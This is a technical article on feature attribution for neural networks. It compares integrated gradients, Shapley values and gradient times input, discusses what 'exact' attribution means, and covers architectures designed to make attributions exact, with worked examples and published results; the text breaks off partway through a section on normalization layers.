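# Approximate feature attribution for unmodified models: what is lost without exact guarantees

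## What an attribution is and what makes one exact

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the parts of the input, so that each part gets a number for how much it contributed. If a bank's model scores a loan application, an attribution gives the number of points that came from income, from existing debts, and so on. Developers use these numbers for debugging, and experts who rely on a model can use them to check it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) computes attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where a specialist can see whether the spots with high attributions are lesions.

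People who produce such an explanation usually work with an unmodified model, meaning a trained model used without changing its architecture or retraining it. Training a model to predict well does not make its output split cleanly into shares. A few networks are exact by construction, meaning that their architecture or training makes a stated attribution identity hold without approximation. Approximate methods are available for the rest. How much the approximation loses depends on what "exact" means, and the literature uses the word in at least three senses.

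### Outputs, features and the reference input

An attribution needs a single number to divide. In a classifier or a language model, that number is usually a logit, the raw score the model gives one candidate answer before it turns all the scores into probabilities. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write the logit of a token $y$ as $\ell_y = h^\top W_y$, where $h$ is the vector the network has computed at the current position and $W_y$ is a vector of weights for $y$.

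Explaining a token's logit rather than its probability can substantially change how the prompt tokens rank. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, explained the logit, log-probability and probability of the same generated tokens in answers to 120 short questions, and compared the resulting rankings. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and only 0.47 between log-probability and probability. A token's probability depends on the logits of all the other candidate tokens as well as its own, so a change in the input can affect it differently from the logit.

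A feature is any unit that receives a share, such as a pixel, a token, or a column of a table. With $d$ features, the input is $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and an attribution is a list of numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one for each feature. A token enters the network as a vector with many coordinates, so researchers usually sum the coordinates' attributions to get one number per token.

How much a feature contributed depends on what the input is compared with. The reference input $x'$, which many papers call the baseline, stands for "no information". It might be a black image, a row of column averages or a string of all-zero token vectors. The model's output there, $f(x')$, is the reference term. It belongs to no feature, so the quantity to divide among the features is the difference $f(x) - f(x')$. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show how much the choice of reference matters in *Local Additive Feature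 Attribution*. Their example is the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, where two different attributions are both correct. With $(0, 0)$ as the reference, each feature gets a half. With $(1, 0)$, the second feature gets everything, because only that feature differs from the reference.

### Three formulas

The cheapest attribution is gradient times input. It multiplies each feature by the derivative of the output with respect to it:

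$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its value. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to explain the multiplication. Suppose someone puts $x_1 = 100{,}000$ dollars into one investment and $x_2 = 1{,}000$ into another, and their capital after ten years is $1.05 x_1 + 10 x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first investment produced 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second only 10,000. The two investments rank in opposite order because the derivative measures the effect of a small change in the amount invested, while the product measures how much each investment contributed to the total.

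In a nonlinear model, the derivative at one point can misstate a feature's contribution. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ no credit, even though $x$ alone caused the rise.

Their remedy was integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight line from the reference input to the actual input:

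$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha (x - x')\bigr) \, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of points.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for splitting a joint payoff among players. Here the players are features. It needs a value function $v(S)$, which gives the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The simplest choice keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values and sets all others to their reference values. One then adds the features one at a time, notes how much each raises the output when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders:

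$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr)$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$. Computing the sum takes $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, one for each subset. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features, but a small image has thousands.

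### The axioms

Researchers usually argue for one formula over another by listing properties, or axioms, that a good attribution should have. Four of these axioms are very common.

- Completeness: the attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Sensitivity: if the input differs from the reference in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to any feature on which the function does not depend.
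- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: two features that are interchangeable in the function, and have equal values in both the input and the reference, get equal attributions.

Completeness is the property that gives attributions a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) points out that completeness lets us read an attribution of 3 as "three of the points by which the output rose", and a negative attribution as lowering the output. The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the computed attributions and $f(x) - f(x')$.

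Integrated gradients is complete because the method splits the output's change along the line into one part per feature. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \, \partial f / \partial x_i$, and the method integrates each term separately, so the results add up to the whole change. The Shapley value is complete because in any single order the successive changes lead from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$. Gradient times input satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom, but neither completeness nor sensitivity. For piecewise linear networks, its attributions add up to the output if one adds a separate term for the network's biases, the constants added inside its layers. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) restates this identity and traces it to earlier work.

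The axioms do not determine a single method, although people often cite them as if they did. For a fixed value function, the Shapley value is the only attribution that satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. But Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) note in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that infinitely many methods satisfy all four when features are continuous. The 2017 paper on integrated gradients included a uniqueness claim, to which other researchers later found counterexamples. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recovered uniqueness only by adding axioms, such as one requiring that a change of units does not change the attribution.

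### A network small enough to check by hand

Take the following network with two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 3 \max(0, x_1 - 1) + 2 x_2 + 0.5$$

The function $\max(0, \cdot)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. Here, $x_1$ has no effect until it passes 1, and each unit beyond that adds 3 to the output. The output is $3 + 4 + 0.5 = 7.5$ at the input $(2, 2)$ and 0.5 at the reference input $(0, 0)$, which leaves a difference of 7 to divide between the two features.

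The straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 2)$ consists of the points $(2\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ is 0 as long as $2\alpha < 1$, which covers the first half of the line, and 3 on the second half. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 2 everywhere. So

$$\phi_1 = 2 \times \left( \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 \right) = 3, \qquad \phi_2 = 2 \times 2 = 4,$$

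and $3 + 4 = 7$, as completeness requires.

The Shapley value gives the same result as integrated gradients. The output is 3.5 with only $x_1$ present and 4.5 with only $x_2$ present, so $x_1$ adds 3 and $x_2$ adds 4 whichever comes first. The two methods agree because the features do not interact in this network. Gradient times input gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ and $2 \times 2 = 4$. These sum to 10, which matches neither the change in output (7) nor the output itself (7.5), and the excess comes from the biases. Gradient times input also ranks $x_1$ above $x_2$, the reverse of the order from integrated gradients.

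### What "exact" can mean

Often an attribution is called exact just because its numbers sum to the right total. This is completeness again, and it is easy to check with two runs of the model and an addition. A wrong total proves that something is missing. Bad numbers can still sum to the right total, though, so completeness proves little about any one share. For example, giving all 7 points to $x_1$ and none to $x_2$ satisfies it. So does multiplying the gradient-times-input values by 0.7, which yields 4.2 and 2.8 but leaves the features in the reverse of the order that integrated gradients gives.

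A stronger requirement is that each number equal a quantity defined in advance, such as the Shapley value for a given value function. For example, the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ outputs 216 at the input $(5, 1)$. With a zero reference, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that integrated gradients assigns 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while the Shapley value assigns 170 and 46. Both attributions are complete and exact for their own method, but neither gives the other method's values. If someone estimates the Shapley value from a single order, with $x_1$ first, the shares are 125 and 91. These sum to exactly 216, so checking the total would not reveal that the share of $x_2$ is about twice its true Shapley value.

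The term "exact Shapley value" leaves the value function unspecified. A value function can fill in reference values for absent features, or it can average the model's output over the training examples that match the features present. Sundararajan and Najmi tried averaging on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten columns, and the seven unused columns received nonzero attributions. Using reference values gave those columns zero, as the dummy axiom requires. *Null importance* (2026) makes the more general point that what one can conclude about a feature from a Shapley value of zero depends entirely on the value function.

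Many users, though, want the numbers to predict what happens when a feature changes. Madsen and colleagues call this agreement and define it with a tolerance: the change in the logit that the attribution implies must lie within $\xi$ of the change observed when the intervention is made. In the small network, the attribution of 3 to $x_1$ exactly predicts the effect of setting $x_1$ to 0, which lowers the output by 3. But setting it to 1 also lowers the output by 3, although the feature moves only half as far. Raising it from 2 to 3 adds 3, twice what one would predict by spreading the attribution evenly over two units.

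Removing several features at once raises a further difficulty. Ancona and colleagues tested whether the attributions of any $n$ features sum to the drop in output on setting all $n$ to zero. They proved that the five methods they compared, gradient times input and integrated gradients among them, all pass for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature leaves no room to record how features work together. (Integrated gradients does pass on the small network, but only because its two features never interact.)

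Even the sign of an attribution can mislead about how the output responds to a change in a feature. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example of the model $x_1 - x_2^2$ with $x_2 = 4$. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the data, independently of $x_1$, its Shapley value is $-3$. If it is spread evenly between 2 and 8 instead, the value is $+12$. The model is the same in both cases, and a small increase in $x_2$ lowers the output at a rate of 8 per unit.

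*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this kind of example. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and the Shapley value, and any class of models about as rich as ordinary neural networks. It shows that someone who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of beating a random guess about whether the output rises or falls when a feature increases. This is because the attribution depends on the model's behaviour all the way out to the reference, so two models can have the same attribution but behave differently near the input. The result describes the worst case, and attributions might still be informative about most of the models that people train. But the paper also reports failures in experiments on eight standard datasets, and its theorem shows that completeness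 does not guarantee accurate predictions about a model's behaviour.

An inexact attribution can still be informative. Nguyen measured large completeness gaps for integrated gradients on a language model, yet the method's rankings beat random ones on 91% of targets in a test that deletes the top-ranked tokens. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with how well a ranking did ($-0.26$).

### Changing the model or keeping it

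A developer who needs a guarantee can build it into the model. Madsen and colleagues trained a language model whose logits are exact sums of contributions from named concepts plus a reported remainder. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) pairs a polynomial network for graph data with a procedure that computes its integrated gradients exactly in a finite number of steps. Each guarantee covers one stated identity and holds for the new model, not for a model already in use. The alternative is to keep the existing model, accept an approximation, and work out how large its error is and whether that error matters for the purpose at hand.

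## What an exact guarantee demands of the model

Converting a model to get exact explanations requires a training run and may reduce accuracy, and the new explanations cannot explain decisions the old model has already made. The benefits vary a good deal between designs.

### Networks without biases

The simplest conversion is to delete the network's biases and retrain it. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) showed in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that for many image classifiers, this makes gradient times input equal to integrated gradients. Gradient times input takes one gradient computation, instead of the 20 to 300 that integrated gradients usually takes.

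The proof rests on a scaling property. A function is nonnegatively homogeneous if

$$F(\alpha x) = \alpha F(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \ge 0,$$

so that doubling the input doubles the output. Now differentiate both sides with respect to $x_i$. By the chain rule, the left side becomes $\alpha$ times the derivative at $\alpha x$, and the right side becomes $\alpha$ times the derivative at $x$. For $\alpha > 0$ the factor cancels:

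$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The derivative is therefore the same at every point $\alpha x$. If the reference input is zero, these points make up the line along which integrated gradients averages the derivative, and the average of a constant is the constant itself. Integrated gradients reduces to $x_i \, \partial F / \partial x_i(x)$, which is gradient times input. (If the output scales with $\alpha^k$ instead of $\alpha$, the same argument gives this product divided by $k$.)

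ReLU, matrix multiplication, convolution, average pooling and max pooling all have the scaling property. Biases break it, since $ax + b$ does not double when $x$ does. Without its biases, the small network from the previous section becomes $3 \max(0, x_1) + 2 x_2$. Its output at $(2, 2)$ is 10, and gradient times input gives 6 and 4, which sum to 10. Gradient times input gave the same attributions for the original network, where they overshot the output of 7.5. They are exact now because removing the biases changed the network's output.

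Hesse and colleagues trained three image classifiers with and without biases on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. In the table below, top-5 accuracy is the share of test images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels. The two right-hand columns show the mean relative difference between gradient times input and integrated gradients.

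| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with biases | Top-5 accuracy, without | Difference from integrated gradients, with biases | Difference, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy falls by at most 1.44 points. The large differences for networks with biases are a good reason not to use gradient times input as a faster substitute for integrated gradients on an unmodified model. The small differences that remain without biases come from approximating integrated gradients numerically, not from the formula.

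But the exact attributions were no better than approximate ones on an ordinary network. Hesse and colleagues blurred pixels in order of their attributions and tracked the network's accuracy or its logit for the correct class. Integrated gradients with 128 steps on the ordinary AlexNet scored slightly better on all four measures than the exact formula did on the bias-free AlexNet. When they blurred the least important pixels first, integrated gradients scored 7.57 and the exact formula scored 7.38, where higher is better and a random order scores 3.7 or 3.8. Small gaps between two different networks mean little, but nothing here suggests that exactness improved the attributions.

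The main benefit of exactness was speed. Speed matters when a developer computes attributions at every training step, for example to penalise a network for relying on the wrong features. Hesse and colleagues estimate that training a ResNet-50 this way would take about 130 times as long with a 32-sample approximation as with their formula. Someone who only needs to explain individual outputs usually has time to compute 128 gradients.

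The guarantee also fixes the reference input at zero. A feature with a value near zero then gets almost no credit, even if the model relies on that value, and the network has to output zero for an all-zero input. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, do not qualify without modification, because their attention weights change when the input is scaled.

### B-cos networks

For any given input, one can write the output of a ReLU network as $W(x)x + b(x)$, where the input-dependent bias $b(x)$ collects the effects of all the biases. B-cos networks have no $b(x)$, and their design also makes $W(x)$ easier for people to read. They replace each linear unit $w^\top x$ with

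$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = |\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \, \hat{w}^\top x,$$

where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1 and $\cos(x, w)$ is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With $B = 1$ this is an ordinary linear unit. With $B = 2$ the output shrinks unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights, so training pushes the weights to resemble the patterns they respond to. For a given input, each layer acts as a matrix, and the product of these matrices is $W(x)$. The output is exactly $W(x)x$, and the features' contributions sum to it.

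This identity ensures that a B-cos explanation always sums to the output, but the explanation can still miss a feature that affects the output. This is because $W(x)$ contains the cosine as if it were a constant, although the cosine depends on the input. Such a quantity is a frozen nonlinearity. Take a single unit with $\hat{w} = (1, 0)$, $B = 2$ and the input $(1, 1)$. The cosine and the output are both 0.71. The B-cos explanation gives 0.71 to the first feature and nothing to the second. Yet setting the second feature to zero raises the output to 1, because the input then lines up with the weights. Integrated gradients from zero gives 1.06 and $-0.35$, which also sum to 0.71, and the negative value shows that the second feature lowers the output.

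The early B-cos networks required training from scratch. In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) instead converted existing image classifiers. They first rewrote each network as an equivalent B-cos network with $B = 1$ and its biases intact. Then they set $B$ to 2 and the biases to zero, which changed the function, and fine-tuned the network on ImageNet to recover its accuracy.

A small vision transformer converted in this way was 9.0 times faster to reach the accuracy of a B-cos network trained from scratch. For DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, the speedup was 4.7 times in the paper's main figure and 5.0 in its results table. These figures compare conversion with training from scratch, but someone who already has a working model isn't choosing between those two. For them, conversion requires 10 passes through ImageNet for the small vision transformer and 66 for a large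 one. Two of the twelve networks never caught up with their counterparts trained from scratch, so they have no speedup.

Five of the twelve converted networks were more accurate than the originals. DenseNet-121 went from 74.4% to 76.3%. The biggest loss, from 80.9% to 77.3%, was in a ResNet-50 whose original training had been longer and more elaborate. Some of the gains may simply come from the extra training, which helps less when a network has already been trained extensively.

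Removing the biases clearly improved the explanations in a test by Arya and colleagues. They placed images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the attribution for a class landed on the image of that class. A converted ResNet-18 scored 87.6 without biases and 47.2 with them, at almost the same accuracy.

### B-cos language models

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, applied the idea to BERT and two related language models, used here to classify text. They removed every bias, set $B$ to 1.5, and fine-tuned the models for the classification task and the new architecture at the same time. Accuracy fell by about 1% on news topics and hate speech. On film reviews it fell by 4.21 points, from 94.06% to 89.85%. Twenty extra rounds of pre-training raised it to 91.75%.

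The main test of the explanations is comprehensiveness, which measures how much masking the highest-ranked tokens lowers the probability of the predicted class. A larger drop is taken to mean a better explanation. The table gives the scores on news topics (AG News), film reviews (IMDB) and hate speech (HateXplain). "Post-hoc" methods work on a finished model. One of them, LIME, fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the input.

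| Explanation and model | AG News | IMDB | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best post-hoc method, ordinary BERT | 52.16 | 58.29 | 44.86 |
| Best post-hoc method, B-cos BERT | 57.99 | 70.05 | 44.93 |
| B-cos explanation, B-cos BERT | 64.22 | 75.33 | 59.66 |
| LIME, ordinary BERT | 44.95 | 51.45 | 22.64 |
| LIME, B-cos BERT | 57.99 | 70.05 | 40.84 |

Wang and colleagues report an average lead of 14.63 points for B-cos explanations. That figure compares B-cos explanations of the converted BERT with post-hoc explanations of the ordinary one, so it reflects a change of model as well as a change of method. On the converted model alone, the average lead over the best post-hoc method is 8.75 points. LIME gains 13 to 19 points when applied to the converted BERT instead of the ordinary one, but with the same change of model, a sampling estimate of the Shapley value dropped from 43.96 to 15.90 on AG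 News.

The converted model also behaves differently from the original. In the hate-speech test set, people had labelled 49.02% of the texts containing the word "black" as positive cases. The ordinary BERT flagged 52.94% of them, the B-cos version with $B = 1.5$ flagged 56.86%, and one with $B = 2.5$ flagged 73.53%. An auditor who used the converted model to measure a deployed classifier's bias would get the wrong answer.

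Where converting the model is acceptable, the explanations are quick to compute. In a timing test on film reviews, a B-cos explanation took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds for the fastest post-hoc method and 37 seconds for Shapley sampling.

### Polynomial networks

Removing biases gives exact integrated gradients only when the reference input is zero. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* presents APEX, a framework whose graph network allows any reference input. Graph networks work on data made of connected nodes, such as the atoms of a molecule. APEX relies on Gauss–Legendre integration, which takes a weighted sum of a function's values at $m$ specific points. This sum equals the exact integral for any polynomial of degree up to $2m - 1$.

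The network therefore has to be a polynomial. APEX replaces ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned, and replaces the usual normalization with multiplication by learned constants. Squaring doubles the degree, so a network with $L$ blocks has degree at most $2^L$ and its derivatives have degree at most $2^L - 1$. This means $2^{L-1}$ points are enough. With four blocks, the derivatives have degree at most 15, and eight points are enough. In the experiments, the completeness gap at eight points fell to the level of 32-bit rounding error.

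The accuracy cost was small on all five datasets:

| Dataset | Ordinary graph network | Polynomial network |
|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes (synthetic) | 97.29% | 96.43% |
| BBBP (molecules) | 89.90% | 89.85% |
| BACE (molecules) | 83.62% | 84.34% |
| Graph-SST2 (text) | 90.95% | 90.23% |
| Mutagenicity (molecules) | 81.78% | 80.98% |

The polynomial network trained for longer than the ordinary network on three of the datasets. The gap was largest on Mutagenicity, where the polynomial network made 800 passes through the data and the ordinary network made 100. The networks are also small, with fewer than 800,000 parameters. Each further block doubles the number of points, so a network with 20 blocks would need more than 500,000, and repeated squaring can make the numbers inside a deep network grow extremely large. The guarantee also rules out ReLU, softmax attention and batch normalization. It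 suits a developer who is already building a shallow graph model, but it is hard to see how it would help with a large language model.

### Training on subsets of the features

An exact Shapley value needs the model's output for every subset of features, including subsets it was never trained on. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) dealt with this in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* by training a forecaster on incomplete inputs. Their model, SHAPformer, predicts electricity demand for the coming week. During training, they hid each group of features half of the time by setting its attention weights to zero. The value function $v(S)$ is then the model's forecast from the groups in $S$ and needs no reference values.

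The number of subsets is still a problem, but grouping the inputs makes it manageable. Hertel and colleagues used data from a German grid operator and sorted the 2,184 numbers behind each forecast into 13 groups, one for each of seven days of past demand and one for each of six calendar and weather variables. This leaves $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ subsets. The resulting Shapley values are exact for the groups, but they do not show which hours within a day mattered. Each additional group doubles the computation, so with many more groups one would have to go back to sampling subsets.

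SHAPformer's forecast error was 265.9 megawatts, about 1% higher than a standard Transformer's 263.1. An explanation took 0.6 seconds, while the usual sampling method took 484 seconds to explain the standard Transformer and gave only an approximate result. Hertel and colleagues write that SHAPformer took two to ten times as long to train as the comparison models, but the training times in their results table are about 12 and 13 times those of the standard Transformer.

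The two forecasters are almost equally accurate, but their explanations differ. SHAPformer's most important feature was past demand. In the sampled explanations of the standard Transformer, the hour and the day of the week ranked first, and past demand counted for much less. The different explanation methods may account for some of this, but Hertel and colleagues think that the models have learned different things, and that a forecaster can reasonably rely on either the calendar or recent demand. More generally, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, a complete ranking of them cannot be both faithful and stable. A conversion can therefore preserve accuracy and still change which features matter.

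### Exact sums over groups and concepts

Some designs give exact attributions for groups of features but not for single features. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2025) keeps the weights of a trained network unchanged and adds two trained components around it. One selects groups of features, and the other gives each group a weight $c_i$. The network makes a separate prediction $y_i$ from each group, and the final output is exactly $\sum_i c_i y_i$.

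They used groups because one contribution per feature cannot represent features that act together. They proved a lower bound on the error of any such one-per-feature account for a simple class of polynomials, and proved that groups can bring the error to zero if there is one for each term of the polynomial. In their calculations the lower bound grew exponentially with the number of features. (It adds up errors over all subsets of features, however, and the number of subsets itself grows exponentially.)

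The predictions changed even though the weights were frozen. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, the original network was wrong on 9.7% of images and the sum of parts on 26.7%. On a reading-comprehension task, the error rose from 31.8% to 36.6%. Each group contains only a fifth of the features, so the network never receives a whole image. The explanation also doesn't show how the network got from a group's features to $y_i$. Of all these conversions, the one that leaves the original weights unchanged loses the most accuracy.

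Steerling-8B, the language model that Madsen and colleagues built around named concepts, divides the output among concepts rather than inputs. Just before the final layer, it splits its internal vector $h$ into a part $\hat{k}$ made of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, a part $\hat{u}$ made of concepts without labels, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. The final layer is linear, so the logit splits the same way:

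$$\ell_y = W_y^\top \hat{k} + W_y^\top \hat{u} + W_y^\top \varepsilon$$

This sum is exact partly by definition. The remainder is whatever is left of $h$ after subtracting the other two parts, so the equation would hold for any set of concepts, including meaningless ones. The method's value depends on whether training makes the remainder small and the labels accurate, and both have to be measured. The sum also begins late in the computation, so it shows how much a concept added to the logit but not why the earlier layers activated that concept.

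To estimate which prompt tokens mattered, Steerling still uses integrated gradients, approximated with a finite number of steps. The model learned to write by filling in masked words, so it has a trained representation of a missing token, which makes a better reference input. Madsen and colleagues seem to overstate this advantage when they describe the whole path from the mask to the actual token as consisting of states the model was trained on. Each position in training holds either a mask or a token, and the points in between are blends of the two that never occur.

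Steerling's exact guarantee required training a language model from scratch on about 1.35 trillion tokens, after labelling more than a trillion tokens of text with concepts. The concept layer accounts for 4% of the parameters. Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the concept layer from the effect of using less training computation. In controlled experiments on smaller models, adding the layer caused a small loss that did not grow with scale. All of these figures come from Guide Labs, which developed Steerling and has a commercial interest in showing that interpretability requires little sacrifice.

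### What exact values still do not tell

The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to exact integrated gradients and exact Shapley values, so computing them more precisely does not help. The theorem covers zeros as well as signs, so an attribution of zero does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues give a medical example in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria for a clinical trial had no effect on the treatment's measured benefit. That conclusion does not follow without further assumptions about the model.

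Part of the theorem does not apply to one of the conversions, the bias-free network. The proof needs a class of models so flexible that behaviour near the input barely constrains behaviour far away. Bias-free networks are not that flexible, because the scaling property fixes their output along the line from zero through the input. Dividing a feature's exact attribution by the feature's value gives the derivative at the input, which shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. This works only for a zero reference and a nonzero feature, and it does not extend to large changes.

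For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the model again, as often as needed to answer the question. A bank that wants to know whether a higher income would have changed a decision can test this on its existing model, without converting it.

Huang and Marques-Silva make a separate criticism of exact Shapley values, based on logic. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, but no longer do so if any feature is removed. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set and irrelevant otherwise. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) presents a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation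 of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

A model with two features is enough to see how this happens. Suppose all four inputs are equally likely:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input $(1, 1)$ the output is 1, and $x_1 = 1$ guarantees it whatever $x_2$ is. So $x_1$ is relevant and $x_2$ is not. If the value function averages the output over the absent features, its value with no features known is 1.5. Learning $x_1$ first changes the average to 1, a step of $-0.5$, and learning $x_2$ afterwards changes nothing. In the other order, $x_2$ lowers the average from 1.5 to 0.5, a step of $-1$, and $x_1$ then raises it by 0.5. Averaging over the two orders gives $x_1$ a Shapley value of 0, even though it alone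 determines the prediction, and gives the irrelevant $x_2$ a value of $-0.5$.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that this is the correct answer to a different question. Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ should expect a lower output, and the Shapley value reflects that. The criticism applies when users read the values as showing what the prediction depends on, as many probably do.

A later paper, *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), argues that the failures come solely from the choice of value function, not from the Shapley formula. If the value function equals 1 when the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 when they do not, then $x_1$ in the table above gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. *The Explanation Game* (2025), a follow-up by the critics, also keeps Shapley values but changes how to compute them so that the reported failures disappear. Converting to a model like SHAPformer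 does not remove the failures, because its forecasts from incomplete inputs should be close to averages over the hidden features, which is the kind of value function that causes them.

It is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the objection that the examples are small and artificial by arguing that the number of counterexamples is evidence enough. But a long list of constructed functions does not give a failure rate for trained models, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves the distribution of such functions to future research.

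## Choosing a decomposition for a model left as it is

The choice of attribution method for an existing model depends first on what access one has to it. A hosted model may return only its outputs, which rules out every method that needs gradients. Leave-one-out still works, because it only removes one feature at a time, reruns the model, and records how far the output falls. With $d$ features this takes $d + 1$ runs, and the drops need not sum to any particular total. Sampling estimates of the Shapley value also need only outputs. They can be made to sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, but they take many more runs.

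Anyone with the model's weights can also run backward passes, each of which computes the derivatives of one output with respect to all the features. Integrated gradients needs a forward and a backward pass for every point on its line, while most of the methods below need only one of each. These methods save computation by treating parts of the model as linear or constant, and the choice of parts affects the attributions.

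### Gradient times input and its remainder

Gradient times input takes one forward and one backward pass. It uses the derivative at the actual input as if the model were linear all the way to the reference input. A Taylor expansion shows what this leaves out. For a model that one can differentiate twice,

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x) \; - \; \tfrac{1}{2} (x - x')^\top H \, (x - x'),$$

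where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between $x'$ and $x$. With a zero reference, the first sum is gradient times input. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods*, separate the second-order part into terms that involve a single feature, which come from the diagonal of $H$, and terms that involve two features interacting. Gradient times input ignores both kinds.

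For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(2, 3)$, the output is 6. The derivatives are 3 and 2, so gradient times input gives 6 to each feature, a total of 12. This in effect counts the interaction twice, once for each feature, so the expansion subtracts the interaction term, $2 \times 3 = 6$.

A more careful method does not escape this expansion. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, proved that every attribution $\phi$ that satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom (which they call sensitivity) has the form

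$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + \phi(x, R),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors feature by feature and $R$ is the remainder of the Taylor expansion around $x$. The proof is short. Linearity lets one explain the linear part of the expansion and the remainder separately. Completeness and the dummy axiom leave only one way to explain the linear part, since each of its terms depends on one feature. For smooth models, integrated gradients and the Shapley value therefore share the gradient term and can differ only in how they divide the remainder. In the example, both subtract 3 from each feature and arrive at 3 and 3.

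Taimeskhanov and Garreau conclude that methods satisfying these axioms tend to resemble gradient times input. That is only true if the remainder is small. They bound its length by $L d M / 2$, where $d$ is the number of features, $M$ is the largest curvature of the model when all features lie between 0 and 1, and $L$ measures how strongly the attribution reacts to a change in the model. For an image with thousands of pixels, the bound promises little unless the model is nearly linear. The large differences that Hesse and colleagues found between gradient times input and integrated gradients on ordinary image classifiers suggest that the remainder is often large in practice. (Those networks use ReLU, which has a kink, but the result extends to them by smoothing.)

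### Freezing a normalization layer

In language models, the last step before the logits makes the problem particularly clear. Most current models end with RMSNorm, a normalization layer that divides the final vector $h$ by its own typical size:

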